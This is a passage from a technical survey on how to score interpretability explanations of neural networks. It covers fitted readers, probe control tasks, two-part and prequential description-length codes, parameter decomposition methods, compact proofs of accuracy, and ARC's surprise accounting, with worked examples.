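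SHAP and LIME, two popular attribution methods, need an extra step because they give each feature a separate score for every prediction instead of a curve. For both methods, Selbæk and Hammer sort the training rows into 20 bins by the feature's value, average the feature's scores in each bin and join the averages into a curve. They did not test other numbers of bins.

They reject trained students and other flexible readers because these can relearn interactions that the explanation omits, or compensate for a badly estimated curve. Two explanations might then swap ranks when the evaluator changes the student's design. A fixed sum also makes the remaining error easier to interpret. If the features are independent, the summed partial dependence curves are the best additive summary of the model, so the variance they leave unexplained comes entirely from interactions.

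To see how much fitting matters, Selbæk and Hammer also used a regression to set a weight for each curve. The table gives average scores over 13 real datasets and four types of model. Unlike partial dependence, accumulated local effects curves avoid unrealistic combinations of features.

| Source of the curves | No fitted weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
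| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Averages of the model's own predictions | – | 0.781 |

The last row uses the model's predictions instead of an explanation method. Selbæk and Hammer binned these predictions the same way as the SHAP scores and fitted weights to the resulting curves. This scored higher than LIME and only 0.042 below SHAP. Fitting also reduced SHAP's lead over LIME from 0.258 to 0.061. Even a reader with one weight per feature can therefore hide most of the difference between two explanations.

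But the unfitted sum can be unfair to explanations whose curves are useful but on the wrong scale. LIME's procedure shrinks its scores, which fitted weights correct. Dependence between features causes a similar problem for partial dependence. In simulated data, fitting the weights barely raised the score when features were independent, but raised it by 4% to 59%, depending on the type of model, when the correlation between features was 0.85. Publishing both scores would show how much of a low result is due to scale.

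Benchmarks that use Pearson correlation, as Shah and colleagues do for ablations, already allow a little fitting. Multiplying all the forecasts by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the correlation, so each entry in effect gets a fitted scale and constant, but not a separate weight for each component.

A reader with no fitted weights can still ignore the explanation. The SHAP values for a prediction always sum to that prediction minus the model's average prediction. Suppose a reader forecasts a new row by averaging these sums over nearby training rows and adding the model's average back. The forecast is then just an average of the model's predictions for those rows, whatever the individual values are. Values of 2 and 1 would give the same forecast as invented values of −10 and 13, because both pairs sum to 3. Selbæk and Hammer warn against this construction, and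 they check their own reader by damaging the curves and confirming that its score falls.

### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who used probes faced the same problem several years earlier. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The network cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them.

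A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random labels. If a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, its selectivity is 7 points. A small probe that scores 94% and 60% on the same tasks has a selectivity of 34 points, so its result is better evidence about the network despite the lower accuracy on parts of speech.

According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers have since applied this control to alignment maps, but the debate over probes was never resolved. Other proposals were to report accuracy at several levels of complexity, count the bits a probe needs, or use probes trained without labels.

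Using control tasks to limit readers favours selective probes, which can exclude the complex probes needed to find a complicated encoding. Random labels are also harder to fit than a wrong algorithm with a simple structure, so a map that fails on random labels could still match both of the algorithms built from $P$, $Q$ and $R$. Evaluators should therefore include both a plausible wrong algorithm and random networks among the controls.

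### One public reader for every entry

A benchmark can also publish one reader and use it for every entry, so that entrants can't gain by bringing a stronger one. The reader could be a sum for attributions, or a language model with frozen weights and a fixed prompt for text explanations. The organisers must not train it on interventions on the test network, but they could train it on other networks so that it learns how to use explanations.

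The organisers should also run the reader with a blank explanation and credit each entry only with its improvement over that result. If a language model correctly predicts 60% of outcomes with a blank explanation and 65% with an entry's text, the text has added five percentage points. Even with a fixed reader, the organisers still need to limit length, because an entrant could pack a table of answers into a long text.

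A score from a fixed reader reflects only what the reader can extract, which may be less than the explanation contains. If the reader accepted only additive scores, a researcher would have to replace the toy network's logical formula with the less accurate additive attribution. The formula would also score lower if the reader were a language model that misread it.

Selbæk and Hammer accept this limitation and say they measure what a particular form can extract, not what a person can understand. Adding curves for pairs of features would let their reader represent some interactions. But 40 features have 780 pairs, most of which hardly matter, and choosing which to keep would bring back the fitting they wanted to avoid.

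## Charging for the length of an explanation in bits

To stop entrants from packing a table of answers into an explanation, a benchmark can measure the explanation's length in bits and add the bits needed to correct its errors. Unlike a count of parts, this measure also counts information hidden in a very precise weight.

### The two-part code

Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best model of some data gives the shortest complete description of them. The most direct way to measure that length is a two-part code. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a message from Alice to Bob. Both know the questions, but only Alice knows the answers. She first sends Bob a model, then sends whatever he still needs to recover the exact answers.

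In an intervention-prediction benchmark, the questions are interventions and the answers are the measured outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_n$. If an explanation $e$ gives outcome $y_j$ the probability $p_e(y_j)$, its total cost is

$$L(e) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_e(y_j)} ,$$

where $L(e)$ is the number of bits it takes to write $e$ down. An outcome with a forecast probability of 1 costs nothing, one with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. A forecast that was certain and wrong would cost infinitely many bits, so entrants have to state honestly how sure they are.

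Counting the explanation's length in bits removes the advantage of memorising, because a table of the test outcomes adds about as many bits to the explanation as it saves in corrections.

### Four entries for the toy network

Four entries compete to predict the output of the toy network with 30 components (1 if at least one of A and B and at least one of C and D are intact) after random ablations:

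- **No explanation.** This entry gives an output of 1 the same probability, 9/16, for every ablation. Each outcome then costs 0.989 bits on average.
- **The additive attribution.** Its four scores are equal, so its forecast depends only on how many of the four components are intact. There are 27,405 ways to choose four components out of 30, so naming them takes 15 bits. The entry also states the probability of an output of 1 for each count from zero to four, which takes five 8-bit numbers. That makes 55 bits. The output is uncertain only when exactly two of the four are intact, which happens in 6/16 of ablations. In those cases the output is 1 with probability 2/3 and costs 0.918 bits on average, so the average over all ablations is 0.344 bits.
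- **The logical formula.** Naming the components takes 15 bits, choosing one of the three ways to pair them takes 2, and choosing "or" within the pairs and "and" between them takes another 2. The formula is 19 bits long and makes no errors.
- **A neural network.** It has 10,000 weights of 8 bits each, or 80,000 bits. Suppose it has learned the rule perfectly.

| Entry | Bits to state it | Bits per intervention | Total for 1,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
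|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0 | 0.989 | 989 | 988,699 |
| Additive attribution | 55 | 0.344 | 399 | 344,416 |
| Logical formula | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Neural network | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 |

The neural network comes last with 1,000 scored interventions, far behind even the entry with no explanation, but second with a million. It overtakes the additive attribution after about 232,000 interventions, when encoding the attribution's errors has taken as many bits as encoding the network's weights. The network rises in the ranking without becoming any easier to read, because the fixed number of bits for its weights is averaged over more interventions and falls from 80 bits per intervention to 0.08.

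The formula wins at both sizes because it makes no errors. A readable account of a real network will nearly always make some, so a more accurate black box will overtake it if the test is long enough. The crossover also depends on how precisely the entrant writes the weights. It comes at about 929,000 interventions with 32 bits per weight, and would come at about 29,000 with one bit per weight if the network still worked. Yang and colleagues point out that any two-part code for a neural network requires choosing a precision, and that this choice affects the balance between the two parts.

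On short tests, the same length penalty can be too harsh. The additive scores that Shah and colleagues fitted to ResNet-50 had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured outcomes. If outcomes and errors follow bell curves, forecasts with correlation $\rho$ save $\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$ bits per outcome, or about 0.40 bits here. Writing down 22,720 scores for one photograph at 8 bits each takes 181,760 bits, so the scores would shorten the total code only if the test included more than about 460,000 ablations for that photograph. On any smaller test, the two-part code would rank the scores below no explanation.

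### The prequential code

Alice can also send Bob a trained neural network without sending any weights. In a prequential code, a learner predicts each outcome before seeing it, pays for its surprise and then trains on the outcome. If $p_{j-1}$ is the learner's forecast after training on the first $j-1$ outcomes, the total cost is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{j-1}(y_j)} .$$

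*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of the untrained network and agree on a training procedure. Alice encodes the first outcome using the network's forecast, Bob decodes it, and both train their copies on it. They repeat this for each remaining outcome. At the end, Bob has all the outcomes and an exact copy of Alice's trained network.

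This method suits neural networks because sending the weights of a large network directly could take billions of bits, many of which might make no difference to its forecasts. It also avoids the need to choose a precision for the weights or decide how many of them matter. In practice, researchers train on batches of outcomes to save computation.

The total includes both the cost of learning and the cost of whatever the learner can never predict. Two measures from 2026 separate them:

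- The prequential regret of Yang and colleagues is $L_{\text{preq}}$ minus the bits that the final network needs for the same outcomes.
- The excess description length of Donoway and colleagues is $L_{\text{preq}}$ minus the bits that the final network would need for equally many new outcomes.

Regret and excess description length differ when a network memorises. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 coin flips until it has memorised them all. Encoding the flips during training takes about 1,000 bits, and encoding them with the final network takes none, so the regret is about 1,000 bits. Encoding 1,000 new flips would still take about 1,000 bits, so the excess description length is near zero. A benchmark should use excess description length, because it counts only what helps with new questions.

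Regret is more firmly linked to the size of the trained network. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier argued informally that a prequential code must contain a description of the network, since Bob ends up with a copy. Yang and colleagues proved a version of this for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. They showed that the regret is, on average, at least the description length of the trained weights in a code suited to the training procedure. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, regret also correlated at 0.9 or higher with the gap between training and test performance.

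*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, 2020) used such codes to score probes well before this. It replaced a probe's accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to a recipient who already has the network's internal values. A probe that needs many examples or many weights to reach high accuracy gets a worse score than one that needs fewer.

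### Ease of learning is not readability

A prequential code may assign the toy network's black-box rival far fewer than 80,000 bits. Suppose the rival needs 5,000 ablations to learn the rule, forecasts no worse than the overall frequency until then and makes no errors afterwards. Its code length is then at most about 4,900 bits, and it overtakes the additive attribution after about 14,000 interventions instead of 232,000. But it still has the same 10,000 weights, which are no easier for people to read.

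The charge also depends on what the learner knows at the start. A learner might start by treating all of the roughly 330,000 formulas of the toy rule's form as equally likely, then drop those that the outcomes contradict. Its total charge would be at most 19 bits, however long the test. The prequential code therefore measures how easily a particular learner picks up the rule from a particular starting point.

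The bit count excludes whatever Alice and Bob share in advance, including the network's starting weights. Donoway and colleagues use this to study whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something new or brings out an ability it already had, since a model that already predicts the labels needs few bits for them. In a benchmark, however, an entrant could train a network on a million ablations beforehand, present it as the starting point and need almost no bits. The organisers would therefore have to fix the starting weights and the training procedure, as well as the order of the interventions, which also affects the total.

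The prequential code is therefore better for measuring the black-box predictor than for choosing the winner. A short code length shows that the outcomes contain regularities that a learner can find quickly, and a good explanation should capture those regularities.

### Fixed budgets and accuracy thresholds

A one-off charge for length matters less as the number of test interventions grows. The simplest way to prevent this is to set a maximum length and rank the entries within it by accuracy alone. A limit of 100 bits would admit the formula and the additive attribution for the toy network and exclude the neural network, whether the test had a thousand interventions or a billion. The organisers have to choose the limit without knowing how long a good explanation is, and a limit of 18 bits would exclude the correct formula.

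Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose setting a minimum faithfulness and choosing the least complex explanation that reaches it. They start from the two-part code, in which the length of the explanation measures its complexity and the length of the corrections measures its lack of faithfulness. Statisticians usually have to trade the two off, because noise makes it unclear how closely a model should fit the data. Interpretability researchers know the network exactly, so they can decide how faithful an explanation must be before minimising its complexity.

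The length of the test then no longer affects the ranking, but the threshold does. Suppose nobody has found the toy network's formula. If entries must explain 50% of the variance, the additive attribution qualifies with 57% and wins with a length of 55 bits. If they must explain 90%, only the neural network qualifies, so it wins even though it takes 80,000 bits. A benchmark could combine a threshold with a maximum length and accept that sometimes no entry will qualify. It could also publish each entry's length and error instead of naming a single winner, so that readers can apply their own limits.

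Gauderis and colleagues also require an explanation to describe each of the network's parts well enough for someone to reconstruct what that part does, within a chosen tolerance. This would exclude many black boxes, because a model that imitates only the final outputs would fail. The reconstruction error can also be measured on interventions instead of ordinary inputs, which tests whether the explanation gets causes right.

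### Charging again on every input

A third way to stop the charge from fading is to count the part of an explanation that each input uses. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced a method based on this idea, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. APD treats a network's weights as one list of numbers and splits it into several lists of the same length, called parameter components, which add up to the original. One parameter component can involve many neurons in several layers. The motivation, according to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), is that training encodes a network's mechanisms in its weights, so the weights are a natural place to look for them.

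Ideally, each input needs only a few parameter components, and each of these is simple. The measure of simplicity is rank. A weight matrix of rank one responds to a single pattern in its input and produces a single pattern in its output, while a matrix of rank two combines two such responses. With $C$ parameter components in total, the description length for an input $x$ is

$$L(x) = \sum_{c \text{ active on } x} \Big( \log_2 C + \alpha \sum_{l} \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l}) \Big),$$

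where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in weight matrix $l$. Naming an active component takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and stating how strongly it acts takes $\alpha$ bits for each rank.

For example, let $C$ be 1,024 and $\alpha$ be 8. A rank-one component takes 18 bits on every input where it is active. If two such components are active on the same 50 inputs, they take 1,800 bits separately but only 1,300 as a single rank-two component, which needs only one name. If they are active on two separate sets of 50 inputs, they still take 1,800 bits separately, but merging them would take 2,600. The total is therefore shorter when components that are active together are grouped. The value of $\alpha$ determines how finely the network is divided. At $\alpha = 0$ everything merges into one component, the original network, and a very large $\alpha$ leaves only rank-one components.

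Neither the number of active components nor their rank changes smoothly, so APD trains on approximations:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much each parameter component affects the output on an input.
2. Run the network with only the highest-scoring components and train them to reproduce the original output.
3. Penalise active components for having high rank.
4. Train all the components to add up to the original weights.

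### What parameter decomposition has recovered

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One network represented 5 input features in 2 internal dimensions, and another represented 40 in 10. In both, APD found a component for each feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with cosine similarities above 0.99, but were about 7% to 11% too small.

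A third network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so each neuron had to contribute to several of them. APD found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of a second function. When the researchers split the 50 neurons across two layers, APD found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed functions. The method was also sensitive to its settings, and every component took as much memory as the whole network.

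Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. For every input, a small learned function predicts each subcomponent's importance. Training then ablates the unimportant ones by random amounts and requires the output to stay the same. On the two networks that squeeze features together, the method recovered the correct directions, and their sizes to within about 1%. It also worked on a three-layer network and on others that APD could not decompose.

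The two methods gave different results for the network with 50 neurons. APD split the weights leading out of the neurons into about 100 components, one for each function. The newer method found a single component of rank 50 that the network uses on every input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey believe the single component is right and APD's split came from a badly chosen setting. A short description length therefore did not guarantee the right decomposition even for a tiny network.

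### Why short descriptions also need ablation tests

The formula for $L(x)$ counts the bits needed to name the active components but not the bits needed to describe the components themselves. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this lets a lookup table score well. The table has a separate component for each training input, which gives the right output on that input by itself. One last component, which is never active, makes the total equal the original weights. Each input then needs only one active component, and naming one out of a million takes about 20 bits. The components reproduce every training output but have nothing to do with how the network works.

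An ablation test detects this trick. If a component is really inactive on an input, removing it, keeping it or partly removing it should make no difference, in any combination with other inactive components. The lookup table works only when all the inactive components are removed, because the made-up weights of any that remain will disrupt the output. The stricter test also makes it possible to combine explanations, because the components that explain one input do not interfere with those that explain another.

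Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues built this test into a third method, adversarial parameter decomposition. During training, an optimiser searches for the ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that damage the output most. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The resulting decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one word position. Under Braun and colleagues' formula, naming those 205 takes about 2,700 bits.

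The original model had a loss of 2.71 in predicting text, where lower is better. The loss rose to 2.84 when the unimportant subcomponents were ablated by random amounts, and to 2.94 when only the important ones were kept. The model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the shortest descriptions leave out much of what it learned later. The decomposition was also robust only to limited attacks. The divergence from the original outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, but 40.2 after 320 steps.

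Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring a decomposition to be robust to the ablations that people would actually want to perform, rather than to every possible attack. Inactive mechanisms add small amounts of noise that normally cancel out, but an attacker can stop this cancellation by removing exactly those whose noise has one sign. They also used the decomposition for a new task, editing a single subcomponent by hand to change which emoticons the model predicts.

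The description length also omits a second neural network, which the method uses to find out which subcomponents matter on a new input. This network reads the language model's internal values. With the layer sizes the researchers list, its eight layers contain about 400 million weights, six times as many as the model it helps to explain. A benchmark that accepted such a decomposition would have to count those weights too, or require entrants to state more briefly when each subcomponent matters.

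In the Alignment Forum post announcing the work, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers describe parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. One commenter doubts that transformers, the type of network behind language models, are sparse enough to have explanations that are both short and complete. The 67-million-parameter model does not settle this, because the short descriptions of it are still incomplete.

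### The language in which bits are counted

A length in bits always depends on a language. The toy formula takes 19 bits in a language with short symbols for pairs, "or" and "and". Suppose instead that the language keeps its short form for additive scores but requires entrants to write every interaction as a product of component states. The same rule then becomes

$$ac + ad + bc + bd - abc - abd - acd - bcd + abcd .$$

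Naming one of the 31,931 possible terms takes 15 bits and each coefficient takes 8, so the nine terms take 207 bits. On a test of 400 ablations, the additive attribution would now win with a total of about 193 bits, although the network, the forecasts and the outcomes are unchanged.

The length of a single number also depends on how it is encoded. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 is short because it equals 1/10, while 0.02234 is long because it equals 1,117/50,000. The usual binary floating-point format uses the same number of bits for both and can't represent 0.1 exactly. In an extreme case, a language could include a one-bit symbol meaning "run the original network", and that symbol would be the shortest perfect explanation of any behaviour.

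A standard theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. This limit is useful when explanations differ by millions of bits, but it helps little with the toy network, where the formula and the additive attribution differ by only 36 bits and a translator could be much longer than that.

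Choosing a language means assuming in advance which explanations are plausible, because every efficient code corresponds to a probability distribution in which shorter descriptions are more likely. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a distribution that favours forms people usually find readable, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. They prove that if a code ranks descriptions by how easily people can interpret them, then shortening a description without changing what the network computes never makes the overall explanation longer. But how easy a description is to interpret depends on the reader's goals and background, and they offer no way to measure it directly.

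Bushnaq and colleagues face a similar difficulty with parameter decomposition. Their method shortens the description of the weights used on each input. They call this a proxy for their goal, a short description of the computation those weights carry out, and say the field has no general measure of how simple a computation is.

Before anyone submits an entry, a benchmark's organisers can at least publish the language and a program that counts the bits. They can also recount the entries in a second reasonable language and treat two entries as tied if their order changes. They still need to limit computing time, because in a retraining benchmark with public training data, an entrant could submit the original training script, which can be very short.

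## Charging for coincidences and for length of proof

A description of a network's behaviour can be short because it omits the network's internals. Suppose a circuit of many logic gates outputs TRUE on every input. The shortest description of its behaviour is "always TRUE", which is correct but leaves out the gates. Explaining why this circuit never outputs FALSE requires a longer account. Researchers have proposed two penalties that could favour such an account. One is based on the length of a proof about the network, and the other on the number of coincidences the explanation leaves unexplained.

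### Proving how often a network is right

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, differing only in their random seeds, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers then proved lower bounds on this accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

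Each proof has a mathematical argument and a calculation. The argument shows that a certain program, given the weights of any network of this type, never returns a figure above that network's true accuracy. The calculation is a record of running the program on one network's weights. It makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting its arithmetic operations.

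The brute-force proof runs the network on every input, so it gives the exact accuracy but is extremely long. The trivial proof is short but useless, because it shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Proofs between these extremes use facts about how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that the network's single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number and then copies whatever it attends to, and that the order of the numbers hardly matters.

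A medium-length proof uses the fact that the network must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The program checks these simpler inputs and assumes the worst possible order. Shorter proofs approximate parts of the network instead of checking every set of three numbers.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
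|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| At most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% | $2^{14}$ |
| Shorter proof | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Shorter proof without the averaging step | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column measures how little understanding a proof uses. It counts the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure are correct.

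The averaging step shows how understanding improves a bound. Suppose researchers need a lower bound on $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$, but checking every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$ would take too much computation. Let $f = 10y$ and $g = -10y$, where $y$ is 0 or 1. The true sum is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −10, because $f$ is lowest at $y = 0$ and $g$ is lowest at $y = 1$. If the researchers know that $g$ barely depends on $z$, they can average $g$ over $z$ and move that average from the second term to the first. The bound is then exactly 0.

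Proofs of the same length also gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the researchers' description more closely. The approach also worked on longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The medium-length proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

Gross and colleagues compare their proofs to ablation. A proof sets the unexplained parts of the network to whatever values would do the most damage, rather than to zero or an average. An explanation therefore gets no credit for a part it leaves unexplained, even if that part is harmless in practice.

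### Proofs for other tasks

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to networks with one. These networks add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The researchers found that the layer's neurons together approximate an integral, each supplying the area of one rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the layer's error without running it on every input. In their main network, the bounds were 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, while the true errors were 3% to 5%. The bounds are loose because the researchers know no quick way to work out how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

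Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had studied such networks and disagreed about the algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues wrote a verifier, a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed accuracy:

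1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. For each input, calculate how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its scores for wrong ones.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could change that lead.
4. Count the inputs where the lead is larger than the possible change.

If the idealised network scores the correct answer 5 points above every other answer, and the real network's differences from it can reduce that lead by at most 3 points, the real network must also answer correctly. The verifier has to check the explanation, because otherwise an entrant could simply claim a high accuracy.

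The researchers tested this on 100 networks. An earlier account, in which each neuron treats certain sets of rearrangements alike, gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. Their own account, which also describes how the neurons work together, gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, and computing it took about a third as long as brute force. The guarantee was near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the others. The researchers found that many of the networks where it failed departed from their account in specific ways. Among the networks without such departures, the average was 91.7%.

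The earlier account had also passed an intervention test. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that the account could not fit, and the results again supported the account. The proofs therefore exposed a gap that the interventions had missed.

However, a guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues accept that the earlier account contains real observations and that their own proof for it may have been too pessimistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe compact proofs as a way to evaluate mechanistic explanations from any source, but turning an informal explanation into a proof takes skill and judgement, so scores on a benchmark that used compact proofs would also depend on who wrote them.

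*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to avoid writing each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a trained tool that describes a network's internal values at many layers with one shared list of features. The paper sets out how to turn any crosscoder into a proof by following its errors through the network. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error at one layer, then at the next layer

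$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l ,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference and $\tau_l$ is the new error it adds. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave useful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

### Why worst-case errors grow

The formula shows why depth is a problem. If every layer can double an error, ten layers can multiply it by 1,024, and a proof has to allow for this even if the errors nearly always cancel. Gross and colleagues met the same difficulty in a network with only one layer. They replaced each of several matrices with a simple approximation that had a small error. The worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, which made the guarantee worthless.

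The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded that work but considers proofs unworkable for large networks. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof has to cover every way parts of a network might interact, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Ruling out these interactions means proving that structure is absent, which is often extremely hard. For example, the digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that each digit appears a tenth of the time.

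ARC therefore prefers heuristic explanations, which give a best estimate instead of a guarantee. They start from the default that no structure exists until someone points it out. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. With no further information, the estimate for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. A proof that the digit for 101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Proofs for all 20 digits bring it to the true sum, 78.

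ARC made a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest number. The explanation roughly follows the medium-length proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees are.

The drawback is that a selective argument can mislead. The digits for 101 and 104 are 5 and 9. Presenting only those two would raise the estimate of the sum to 95, which is further from the truth than the estimate without any argument. A valid proof can understate a network's accuracy but cannot overstate it.

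### Counting surprise in a circuit

Heuristic explanations need a different charge, since a short argument with a wrong estimate is worth little. ARC proposes surprise accounting:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The surprise of the explanation counts how often something in it "just worked out" for no apparent reason, which ARC also describes as the number of free parameters in the explanation. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation. Both are in bits. Their sum resembles a two-part code, but the task is to explain a given network, which can't be replaced with a simpler one.

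ARC's example is a circuit that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight TRUE-or-FALSE inputs. In the top half, seven AND or OR gates combine the inputs, with NOT gates on some of the wires. The bottom half has the same layout and inputs, and a final gate joins the halves.

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
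| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been FALSE, so each adds one bit.

The final gate could have been AND or OR, so specifying that it is OR takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE output now adds only $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.415$ bits.

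The next clue is in the NOT gates. Every wire in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs that carry the circuit's inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Noticing this pattern takes 15 bits. It implies that the two halves tend to disagree, though only slightly at the final gate, where their correlation is −0.125. This raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%, which saves just over 15 bits.

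Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. These seven pairs add seven more bits. Together with the NOT gates, they make the bottom half the negation of the top. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

This 23-bit account is longer than "always TRUE", but it is much more useful for predicting the effects of interventions. For example, it immediately shows that replacing the final OR gate with AND makes the output FALSE on every input, because a statement and its negation are never both true.

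The totals also depend on how many outputs someone has observed. With 53 or fewer, noting only the final OR gate gives a lower total than the complete explanation. With 200, adding the pattern of NOT gates raises the total from 84 bits to 87, even though this pattern is a necessary step towards the complete explanation. A search that added one pattern at a time and accepted only improvements would stop too early. This could matter for ARC's plan to find explanations automatically by adjusting their free parameters in small steps to reduce total surprise while the network trains.

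### A network with ten parameters

*AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of tiny networks, includes one with two internal neurons and ten parameters. It takes two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and outputs the position of the second largest, which here is the smaller. It is wrong on about one input in 13,000.

The network gives each position a score and chooses the higher. The Alignment Research Center showed that the inputs fall into six regions. Within each, the difference between the scores is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive numbers that depend on the region. In four regions the network is right as long as the correct one of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger. In the other two, they have to be almost equal. The count is:

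- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of four parameters is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger in the first four regions
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the last two regions, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ agree to within about one part in $2^{11}$

The total is about 40 bits. The explanation implies an error rate of about one in 13,000, which agrees with the measured rate, so almost no surprise remains. The analysis also let the researchers write down a network of the same size that never makes a mistake.

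### When to stop looking for a better explanation

ARC decides whether 40 bits is good enough by comparing it with the amount of optimisation that produced the network. Choosing the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, is ten bits of optimisation. ARC says someone fully understands a network when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. There is then no reason to expect a better explanation.

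This comparison is easy for the circuit because its designer knew how it was made. He chose the top half at random, copied and negated it to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR gate. This fixed 23 two-way choices, one for each of the 15 pairs of wires, one for each of the seven pairs of gates, and one for the final gate. The explanation also has 23 bits, so there should be no more structure to find.

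For a trained network, nobody knows the figure exactly. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausible for the ten-parameter network because training probably had to make $a_0$ and $a_1$ almost equal. The number of bits in the weights is a loose upper limit, because ten 32-bit weights take up 320 bits, eight times the total surprise.

The limit can still show that an explanation is inadequate. ARC's researchers understood the ten-parameter network by checking its regions one at a time. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so in a much deeper network this method would produce far more bits of surprise than the weights contain. For the 32-parameter network, they used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and they are less sure that they fully understand it. ARC now puts more effort into the matching sampling principle, which it considers an easier goal.

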